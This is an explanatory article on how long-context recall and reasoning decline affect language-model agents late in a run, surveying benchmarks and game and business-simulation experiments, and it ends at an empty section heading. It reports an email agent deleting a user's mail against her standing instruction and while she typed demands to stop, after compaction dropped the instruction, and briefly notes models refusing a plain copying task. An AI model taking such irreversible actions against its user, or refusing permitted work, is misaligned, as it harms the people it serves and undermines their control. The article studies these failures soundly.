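# How declining performance in long contexts changes the behaviour of language-model agents late in a run

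## How a language-model agent remembers a long run

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. A run is one continuous sequence of these steps. Language models recall facts and reason less reliably as the text they have to read gets longer, which researchers call long-context decline or context rot. An agent's text grows with every step, so the agent may well act differently late in a run than early on, even with the same model and instructions. It is harder to say whether the decline causes such a change, because other things also change over a long run.

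In one run from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), OpenAI's model o3-mini managed a simulated vending-machine business, which involved emailing suppliers, stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. The agent treated an order as delivered while it was still in transit, and looked for someone who could fix the supposed problem. Later it stopped issuing its commands in the required format. By message 758 of 2,000, it was writing in plain prose that it would move on to the next day, which had no effect. When a standard message prompted it to continue, it repeated the announcement. This exchange went on for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

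The agent may have failed because the text had become too long for the model to use its instructions well. Or the model may have been copying the agent's own botched commands, which had filled the text. It's also possible that the early examples of correct commands had dropped out of view, since the program showed the model only the latest part of the history. The transcript fits all three explanations, and telling them apart requires knowing how an agent accesses its history.

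### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output (instructions, history, tool results). Its context window is the largest context it accepts, and the output has to fit in the window too.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps a record of a run. The program puts the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one prompt. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model, so each new prompt begins with the full text of the previous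 one. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces its final message.

Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Codex also makes every request self-contained, so it does not rely on the server to store the earlier conversation. When the model chooses step 300, its only information about step 3 is therefore what the program includes in that request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends that agents keep notes outside the context, for example in a file, but a note helps only once something reads it back in. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day to a scratchpad and never retrieved one.

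Because the program sends the history again at every step, the total number of tokens in a run says little about how long the context was. If each step adds $m$ tokens, the context after $n$ steps holds $mn$ of them, while the program has sent

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

If an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each step and resends its whole history every time, its context reaches 200,000 tokens after 200 steps, and it has processed about 20 million tokens in total. Most of the vending-machine runs used around 25 million tokens, but in the standard set-up the model saw at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history in any one request.

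### Full transcript, last k rounds, or summary

The simplest way to give a model the history of its run is to include all of it in the context. Codex does this for as long as the text fits, and so do many experiments in which agents play a game for a modest number of rounds. In these cases the context grows from start to end, so late steps always have a long context.

Many experimenters instead show the model only the last $k$ rounds. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello compared showing the model the full log of a 100-round game with showing it only the last 10 rounds. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tried nine values of $k$, from 0 to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds. They call $k$ the history length. Backlund and Petersson's limit of 30,000 tokens works the same way but counts tokens instead of rounds.

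Under this kind of limit, the context grows to a maximum length and stays there, so growth can't explain a change that starts well after that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached its 30,000-token limit after 51 simulated days on average, and stopped selling anything after 102. This is evidence that growing length isn't the whole explanation, but 30,000 tokens may already have been too many. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse.

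The remaining option is compaction, which replaces older history with a summary or a placeholder. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), coding agents usually compact when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window. The program asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code also keeps the five most recently accessed files. A milder form of compaction blanks out only old tool results. Codex now receives a compacted history that includes an encrypted item, so an outside observer cannot simply read what survived.

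A method like this is hard to avoid in long coding tasks. The runs that Salle and colleagues studied often produced several hundred thousand tokens, for models with windows of 400,000 or 1 million. With compaction, the context repeatedly grows and then shrinks. When they forced compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average; at 380,000 tokens, the Claude and GPT models averaged between 0.7 and 2 times. The context may be much shorter at step 900 of such a run than at step 400, so a plot of behaviour against step number does not show how behaviour changes with context length.

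Some designs also combine these methods. In a business simulation from *AhaBench* (2026), every decision is a fresh request that contains a fixed instruction, the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent events. The instruction stays in roughly the same position each time. Older events are absent from the request, except for any lasting effect on the stock or the cash balance.

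### How long does the text get?

This depends far more on what the program keeps than on how many rounds the agents play. Liu and colleagues record a round of a two-player game in a line such as "R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0", which comes to roughly 15 tokens. Write $L_0$ for the fixed instructions, $b$ for the tokens in one line of the log, $r$ for the tokens of reasoning a player writes in a round, and $p$ for the number of players whose reasoning stays in the history. After $n$ rounds the context holds

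$$L(n) = L_0 + n\,(b + p\,r).$$

If each round adds $b = 15$ tokens to the log and no reasoning is kept, 100 rounds add 1,500 tokens. If 300 tokens of reasoning are also kept per round for each of two players, 500 rounds add 300,000 tokens of reasoning and only 7,500 tokens of log. An allowance of 300 tokens is reasonable, since Liu and colleagues allow their agents up to 500 words a round.

| What the program keeps | Tokens per round | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
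|---|---|---|---|
| Bare log, last 80 rounds only | 15 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Bare log, all rounds | 15 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Log in full sentences, all rounds | about 30 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Bare log and one player's reasoning | 315 | 31,500 | 157,500 |
| Bare log and both players' reasoning | 615 | 61,500 | 307,500 |

The row for full sentences is an estimate for Fontana and colleagues' wordier format, which spells out each player's move and points. An agent that compacts its context when its 400,000-token window is 90% full would first do so after about 585 rounds if it kept both players' reasoning, and after about 24,000 rounds if it kept only the bare log.

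Liu and colleagues found that longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. But their agents see only past moves and payoffs, not their earlier reasoning, so in a two-player game even the longest history tested, 80 rounds, takes up only about 1,200 tokens, or 900 words. At that size, length alone probably explains little of the drop in cooperation. Even an experiment with 500 rounds can therefore provide very little evidence about long contexts.

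### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence on late-run changes comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Fontana and colleagues use, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

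Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can now respond to what the other did before. The standard strategies differ in how much of the past they need:

- Always-defect needs none of it.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it needs one round.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. It needs to know whether a defection has ever happened, however long ago.

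Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 300 points each. A player who always defects against a tit-for-tat player earns 104 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, while the tit-for-tat player earns 99. Two players who always defect earn 100 each.

The usual measure of behaviour is the cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative. A single rate for the whole game doesn't show whether behaviour changed along the way, since an agent that cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 50 has about the same rate as one that tosses a coin throughout. Fontana and colleagues therefore play each game 100 times and also compute the rate for each round.

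The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* states that the game lasts 100 rounds. Even a player with perfect memory might defect late for this reason, because there is no future cooperation left to lose in a known last round. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by telling their agents that after each round there is a 99% chance of another.

### From a longer text to a different choice

The claim that long-context decline changes how agents behave late in a run is really a chain of claims:

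1. The context grows over the run.
2. As it grows, the model recalls less of it or reasons worse from it.
3. Because of this, the agent chooses differently.
4. An observer takes the different choices for a trait, such as distrust or stubbornness, or for learning.

A longer run can lead to a longer context, a longer context to poorer recall, and poorer recall to different choices, but any of these links can fail while the others hold. A short log or a fixed limit stops the context from growing with the run. The link from length to recall is the best established in general terms. Anthropic describes a gradual loss in all models, milder in some than in others, though its size on a given task has to be measured. Poor recall does not necessarily change an agent's choices. An agent that plays tit-for-tat can be wrong about round 12 and still play every move correctly, because it needs only the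 last line of the log. But an agent that plays grim trigger and misses one old defection will go back to cooperating, and may look forgiving.

Some late-run changes in behaviour are learning. An agent that cooperates for a few rounds against an opponent that always defects, and then stops, has learned from the earlier rounds with no change to its weights. An agent that has lost track of the log can show the same drop in cooperation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure recall as well as choices, for instance by asking the model what a player did in round 5, as Fontana and colleagues do in a separate set of games.

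Decline also has two rivals, which can produce a late-run change even in a model that reads a long text perfectly.

Accumulated content can also change an agent's behaviour late in a run. A late history differs from an early one in content as well as length. It may hold forty defections by the same partner, or hundreds of botched commands like those of the vending-machine agent, and a model may respond to them sensibly or merely repeat the pattern. Researchers can test for this by keeping the length fixed and changing the content. In a related game about trust, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced up to 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried.

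The other alternative explanation for a late failure is that part of the history was deleted. Summer Yue, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes asking an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the summary left out the instruction, and the agent began clearing old mail while Yue typed messages telling it to stop. Length mattered only because it triggered the compaction. The original instruction was no longer in the context, so the agent was not disobeying it, and better recall could not have brought it back.

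Timing can help distinguish these causes. A change due to compaction should appear right after a compaction, and restating the lost sentence should undo it. Decline should come on gradually as the context fills and ease when the context shrinks. A response to content should follow the events that prompted it, such as a partner's first defection. Timing is less useful when the program shows only the last $k$ rounds, because an old round disappears every time a new one arrives. The experimenter then has to run the same game with different values of $k$, but changing $k$ changes the length, the content and the amount of deleted history together.

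## Recall decline: finding facts in a long context

The link from a longer context to poorer recall is the easiest part of that chain to test. A researcher chooses a fact and a question about it, places the fact in a body of other text, and asks the question at several lengths. Let $R(L)$ be the share of correct answers when the context holds $L$ tokens. The recall decline between a short length $L_0$ and a long one $L_1$ is

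$$D = R(L_0) - R(L_1),$$

where the fact, the question and the instructions are the same at both lengths and only the surrounding text has grown. A model that answers correctly 98% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 100,000 has declined by 28 points.

In many long-context tests, the task gets harder as the text gets longer. In OpenAI's GraphWalks test, for example, the model reads a list of links between randomly named points and has to search outwards from one of them. Hong (2025), in *Context Rot*, points out that a longer prompt in this test means a larger network to search, so a lower score could come from the length or from the harder problem. Some of an agent's tasks also get harder with length. Counting a partner's defections in a 500-round game is more work than in a 50-round game, even with perfect memory, but reporting what the partner did in round 5 is the same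 task in both.

Even when the question stays the same, $R(L)$ depends on the filler used to pad the context. In Latent List, another test that Hong describes, the model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out lowered models' performance more than padding it with print statements. An agent's filler is mostly its own past actions, which can look a lot like the ones that matter.

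### The needle in a haystack

In the best-known recall test, from 2023, Greg Kamradt hid one sentence (the "needle") in a collection of Paul Graham's essays (the "haystack"). He then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco, which the needle gave as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He varied the length of the haystack and the position of the needle. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a window of 128,000 tokens, became less reliable at recalling the needle above about 73,000 tokens, mainly when the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way through.

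Context windows were growing quickly at the time, from 32,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (Breunig, *The State of Context Engineering*, 2026). Developers used Kamradt's test to show that the new windows worked, and newer models soon scored close to 100%. But the question and the needle share most of their words, so a model can find the answer by matching them. In a talk written up in hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), Hong said that the test had been useful for older models, but is now so easy for leading ones that their scores are little guide to real use.

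Developers also reported results on different tests, which made their models hard to compare. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), Meta had published results for Llama 4 on an unspecified version of the needle test, while OpenAI had used GraphWalks and a test with several needles for GPT-4.1. Amazon had published no long-context results for Nova Premier, despite its 1-million-token window.

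### Where the fact sits

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. A plot of these scores against position is U-shaped. The model got 56% with no passages, slightly better than when the right passage came tenth. The 20 passages totalled only a few thousand tokens. Not every model had this weakness on every task. When the researchers replaced the passages with pairs of random identifiers, Claude 1.3 found the right pair almost every time.

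If recall follows a U-shaped curve, an agent's recall of a past event would fall and then partly recover during a run, because the event moves from the end of the context toward the start. If every round adds the same amount of text, round $t$ sits at the fraction $t/n$ of the log after $n$ rounds. Round 40 is at the end when it has just happened, halfway through after 80 rounds, and a tenth of the way in after 400. Based on position alone, the agent would recall it well at first, badly around round 80, and somewhat better by round 400. If the program shows only the last $k$ rounds, the event moves from the end to the front over $k$ rounds and then drops out.

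It's unclear how much of this effect remains in newer models. Hong tried 11 needle positions and found no notable difference between them. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), which covers a family of models in three strengths, reports a needle test with 15 positions at lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The strongest model recalled well up to about 180,000 tokens, and its losses between 200,000 and 256,000 were mostly in the middle half of the text. The weakest began to decline beyond 64,000. A possible explanation for both results is that recall declines first in the middle of the text when a model nears the limit of what it can handle, and that position matters little below that limit.

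### Claimed length and effective length

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia published in 2024, replaced the single needle with 13 tasks. Some involve several needles at once. In others the model has to follow a chain of variables that refer to one another, find the most common words in a text, or answer questions from documents. The researchers then computed an effective length for each model, the longest context at which it still scored at least 85.6%:

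$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : R(L) \ge 0.856\}.$$

The threshold was the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the threshold at that length. GPT-4's claimed length was 128,000 tokens, but its effective length, the longest at which it met the threshold, was 64,000. These results reflect more than recall decline, since finding the most common words takes more work in a longer text. They still show that a model can score almost perfectly on a needle test while its scores on other tasks drop sharply.

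NoLiMa, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can find a fact when they can't rely on matching words. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is the statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The two sentences have no useful words in common, so the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Missing background knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because the models answered these questions well in short contexts.

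Hong objects that NoLiMa tests two abilities at once, because 72.4% of its needle-question pairs require outside knowledge as well as matching by meaning. A model might find the sentence about Yuki in a long text but fail to connect it to the question. To separate the two abilities, Hong wrote questions that are worded differently from the needle but require no outside knowledge.

### Context Rot

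Hong, a researcher at Chroma, wrote *Context Rot* with Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber in July 2025. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. The company therefore benefits when long contexts look unreliable, but it did publish the code and test material. The report covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

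The main experiments extend the needle test. For each combination of needle and haystack, the team tested 11 needle positions at each of 8 input lengths, up to the limit of each model's context window. The haystacks were Paul Graham's essays and a set of research papers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The team had first adjusted the model's grading instructions until its grades matched those of human graders on more than 99% of about 500 outputs.

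The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The team wrote eight needles that all answered it, some in nearly the same words and some more loosely. To measure resemblance, they used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

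$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. Averaged over five embedding models, the needles for the essays ranged from 0.445 to 0.775.

At short lengths, the stronger models did well even with the needles that matched the question most loosely. As the input grew, all of them got worse, and their performance fell faster with loosely matched needles than with close ones. This is good evidence of recall decline in the strict sense, because the same model had answered the same question from the same needle when there was less irrelevant text, and nothing else had changed.

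Next the team added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The correct needle was advice to write every week. The four distractors were:

- a tip from a college professor to write every day;
- the *worst* advice from a college classmate;
- advice from a classmate back in high school;
- advice from a college classmate that the author no longer considers the best.

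A single distractor lowered performance, and all four together lowered it further. The drop grew as the context got longer, and some distractors caused a larger drop than others. When Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed, they tended to say that they could find no answer, while the GPT models most often gave a confident answer taken from a distractor. In an agent, a confident wrong answer is probably worse, because an agent that finds no answer can look the fact up again.

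All 18 models did better when the team shuffled the haystack's sentences at random, though only slightly according to the write-up of Hong's talk. The team had expected a needle to stand out more in a well-ordered essay, where it interrupts the argument. Similarity of topic between needle and haystack had a less consistent effect. In the essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but in the research papers the needle's topic made almost no difference. Hong draws no general conclusion from this because the test used only two haystacks.

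#### Chat histories

LongMemEval, a test by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to an agent's situation. The model has to answer a question about a long history of chats between a user and an assistant. Hong's team removed 38 questions that were ambiguous or unanswerable and asked each of the remaining 306 twice, once with the full history and once with only the relevant parts. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts averaged about 300.

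Every model did better on the focused version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chats didn't contain the dates. The gap between the focused and full-history scores was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often abstained. Letting a model reason at length before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap.

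This experiment isolates the effect of length less well than the needle tests do. The full histories include some near-misses as well as irrelevant chat, so distraction increases along with length. Whoever prepared the focused version had also already done the searching, so the model only has to do the subtraction. The comparison is still fair for an agent that reads its whole history, because such an agent has to do that searching at every step.

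#### Copying repeated words

In the last experiment, the models only had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple apple apple", with a single variant ("apples") somewhere in it. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words, and all the models did worse as the text grew. This task doesn't meet the strict definition either, because the output grows along with the input. But the team scored each copy by the number of edits needed to correct it, adjusted for length, so the score would have stayed level if the models had made errors at a constant rate per word.

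When models failed, they often kept repeating the common word until they reached the output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce words that weren't in the text once the text reached about 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B's output included repeated statements that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the tasks, in some cases over the risk of reproducing copyrighted material. Position did matter in this task, and models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start.

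No model was best across all the experiments. In the talk, Hong named Claude Sonnet 4 as the strongest at copying and GPT-4.1 as the strongest on the needle test. The report shows that longer contexts hurt recall in these models, but it doesn't identify which part of the model fails.

### How close is this to an agent's history?

An agent's history is repetitive, full of near-duplicates, and coherent, since each step follows from the last. All three features made recall harder in Hong's experiments, so a standard needle-in-a-haystack score is likely to overstate how well an agent recalls facts from its history.

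The difference is largest for near-duplicates. Four distracting sentences make up about a thousandth of a context of 100,000 tokens. In the log of an 80-round game, every line has the same format, and for a question about round 37 the other 79 lines are all distractors. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) notes that earlier work on long contexts had not examined how performance varies with the proportion of distractors. Extrapolating from Hong's four sentences to a log that consists of almost nothing else would therefore be a guess. (Interference among records of the same partner is a large enough subject to need its own treatment.)

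Agents constantly produce text like the fourth distractor, the advice that no longer holds. A vending-machine agent that checks its stock every day accumulates a hundred statements about the number of cans in the machine, each true when it was written. The log of a partner who cooperates for 79 rounds and defects once closely resembles the copying task's row of "apple" with one "apples" in it, and a grim-trigger player needs to find that one line. If there was no defection, the player has to notice its absence. Hong cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models had to recognise that a piece of text was missing, and performance on it also fell as the input grew.

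A fact is easier to find when the question uses the same words. A question about round 37 shares the label "R37" with the line that answers it, which makes the lookup as easy as Kamradt's. An instruction given at the start of a run rarely has this advantage. A newsletter about garden furniture shares no words with "don't delete anything until I say so", and nobody asks the agent a question that would prompt it to look for the rule. This is closer to Hong's tests with needles that only loosely matched the question, where recall declined most steeply.

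The analogy is often weakest on length, because a bare game log is usually far shorter than the texts in which models get worse at recalling a closely matched needle. The copying results show that models can have trouble with very repetitive text at a few hundred words, but copying a text exactly is a different task from looking up one line.

### The best models in late 2026

*Context Rot* describes the models of mid-2025, and recall has improved a great deal since. The most useful test for tracking this improvement is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem on the same subject, among many other requests. It then has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, say the third. The answers to the repeated requests are the needles, and they are near-duplicates by design. The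 hardest common version has eight identical requests. Because that number stays at eight as the conversation grows, MRCR comes close to measuring recall decline in the strict sense. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers were right.

In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared three models that accepted 1 million tokens and found scores from 24.5% to 76% near that length. By September, OpenAI's new model scored 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. AnotherWrapper's leaderboard, *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5% in the shorter range.

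| Model | Scores published | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 98.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 96.3% |

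OpenAI's models went from 36.6% to 96.3% in the longest range within six months. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems right for finding a specific item among a few identical ones in half a million tokens. Newer models have since been released, including the one Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The best models can now probably do at least as well as the September scores.

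The improvement hasn't reached every model that people build agents on. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, lost 17.7 points between the two ranges, while Astra lost 3.7. The gap is wider for small models. *MSA* (2026), which proposes a new way for models to handle very long texts, includes results for several existing models on RULER's needle tasks. Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, scored 48% at 256,000 tokens and 25% at 1 million. The much larger Qwen3-Next-80B was almost perfect up to 128,000 tokens and scored 81% at 1 million. A single model's recall may also vary with its effort setting. OpenAI's table gives the best score at any setting, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls may well run at a cheaper one.

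Small errors also add up over a run. If an agent finds the right fact with probability $R$ each time it looks, and the errors are independent, it gets all $k$ lookups right with probability $R^k$. Over 20 lookups, that is 44% for $R = 0.96$ and 90% for $R = 0.995$. Real errors probably cluster in a few hard questions, so the typical run would do better than this and a few runs would do much worse.

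GraphWalks scores are still lower at 1 million tokens than at 256,000, at least on the version where the model has to search step by step. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. On the simpler version, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at 1 million, so it can find individual links in a text of that size. The larger network accounts for some of the drop on the step-by-step version, and some may come from a decline in reasoning that occurs even when retrieval is perfect.

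In experiments on agents, the model's release date therefore matters as much as the length of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the models whose recall Hong found to decline, so poor recall plausibly contributed when the model stopped selling anything in the vending-machine simulation, even with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Poor recall would be a much less plausible explanation if GPT-6 Astra did the same, because that model can pick out one of eight identical requests in a context more than ten times as long.

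## Reasoning decline: using facts that have been found

A long context can impair an agent's ability to use a fact without impairing its ability to find it, or the reverse. Suppose an agent is playing grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round, and its partner defected in round 12. The agent may fail to find the defection in the log, or it may quote that line correctly when asked and still cooperate. A recall test would detect the first failure but not the second.

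In one test from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B always found a fact placed at a fixed position in contexts of up to 28,000 tokens. When it had to trace a variable through six steps, its accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Each score comes from only 30 trials, but the gap between the two tasks is too wide to be chance.

Even this doesn't fully separate the two abilities. Tracing six steps takes six lookups, and a model that gets each one right 82% of the time will get all six right only about 30% of the time. A better experiment would take the problems the model gets wrong and check that it can find every fact needed to solve them.

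### Problems with filler in the middle

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In a fourth task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. In separate requests, the team asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

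With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral 7B, another small model, recited 99% of the lists of variables, but its accuracy at adding three of them fell from 68% to 2%. The paper reports losses of 13.9% to 85% overall. The largest was Llama's on the addition task, where its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%.

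"Perfect retrieval" overstates some of these results. Llama's recitation of the variables fell by 17 points, and Mistral's recitation of the MMLU problems fell by 28.9. The team tested recitation only on these two models because the closed models sometimes refused to recite. But recitation held up in other cases, so poor recall can't explain the whole loss.

A subtler problem with the inference is that reciting a text on request shows only that a model can find it when told to look. The models did not recite anything before solving the problems, so they may have failed to look up evidence that they could have found. This distinction matters less for an agent than it might seem, since nobody asks it to recite the log before each action.

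The team then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with blank space, and in another version they hid the filler from the model entirely, so that it could see only the evidence and the question, with a gap in the position numbers between them. They also put the blank space before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. Llama lost accuracy in every version:

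| Task | Essays | Blank space | Hidden filler | Blank space first, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

*Points of accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost at 30,000 tokens of filler.*

In one failure, the problem defined x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and gave up.

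The three closed models were tested only on the blank-space version, and their scores mostly fell less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and nothing on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude fell by 67.6 points on MMLU, to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the required form, and its score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

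Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy, in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only the copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. The remedy depends on accurate copying. It also discards the long text, so these results don't show that reciting the evidence would help an agent that keeps its full history in context.

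### Is length itself the cause?

The hidden-filler result looks like strong evidence that length alone harms performance, because the model had nothing left to distract it. Yinuo Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, arguing that hiding the filler leaves an empty gap of thousands of positions, which a model never encounters in training.

To test this, Liu gave small models a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 99% of the questions correctly. When the same text was present but hidden, it answered only about half correctly. Because hiding the text did so much harm, hidden text can't be used to measure how much length lowers accuracy.

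Blank space is also a bad baseline. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with blank space. These are very small models, and Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths, so length may still hurt reasoning there. But Du's losses with blank space and hidden filler probably overstate the effect of length.

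Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, provide more evidence that length alone does not cause the decline, at least on easy problems. They tested nine models on GSM8K problems placed in up to 64,000 tokens of other text. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 100% at every length when the problem came at the end. But the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens when the problem was in the middle of other solved problems.

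In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought every model to within 4 points of its normal score. These models could still do the arithmetic in a long context, but they often did it for the wrong problem.

### Shorter reasoning, fewer checks

Models can lose accuracy on harder problems even when the problem comes last in the context. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They tested five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All five lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In a closer look at 30 problems, most of the loss was on the medium and hard ones. This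 fits with Zhang's results, since Zhang used school mathematics, which a good model rarely gets wrong.

The models also wrote less reasoning. gpt-oss-120b averaged 24,180 tokens of reasoning per problem without the Shakespeare text and 11,876 with it. The largest reduction in any set-up was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed an unrelated exchange. In their reasoning, models identified the extra text as irrelevant and moved on, with no sign of confusion.

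Most of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. With the Shakespeare text in its context, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but wrote 36% less after that point. Rodionov and colleagues also took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue from the same place. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 extra tokens. With the extra tokens, it also wrote "wait" about half as often and was more likely to report the highest level of confidence in the same partial solution.

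This could easily change an agent's behaviour late in a run. An agent that stops rechecking its partner's record, or its own plan, would act on its first conclusion more often. An observer might call it decisive or stubborn, although it had learned nothing that justified more confidence. The experiments used mathematics and science problems, though, so this prediction about agents still needs a direct test.

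### Agents in a growing environment

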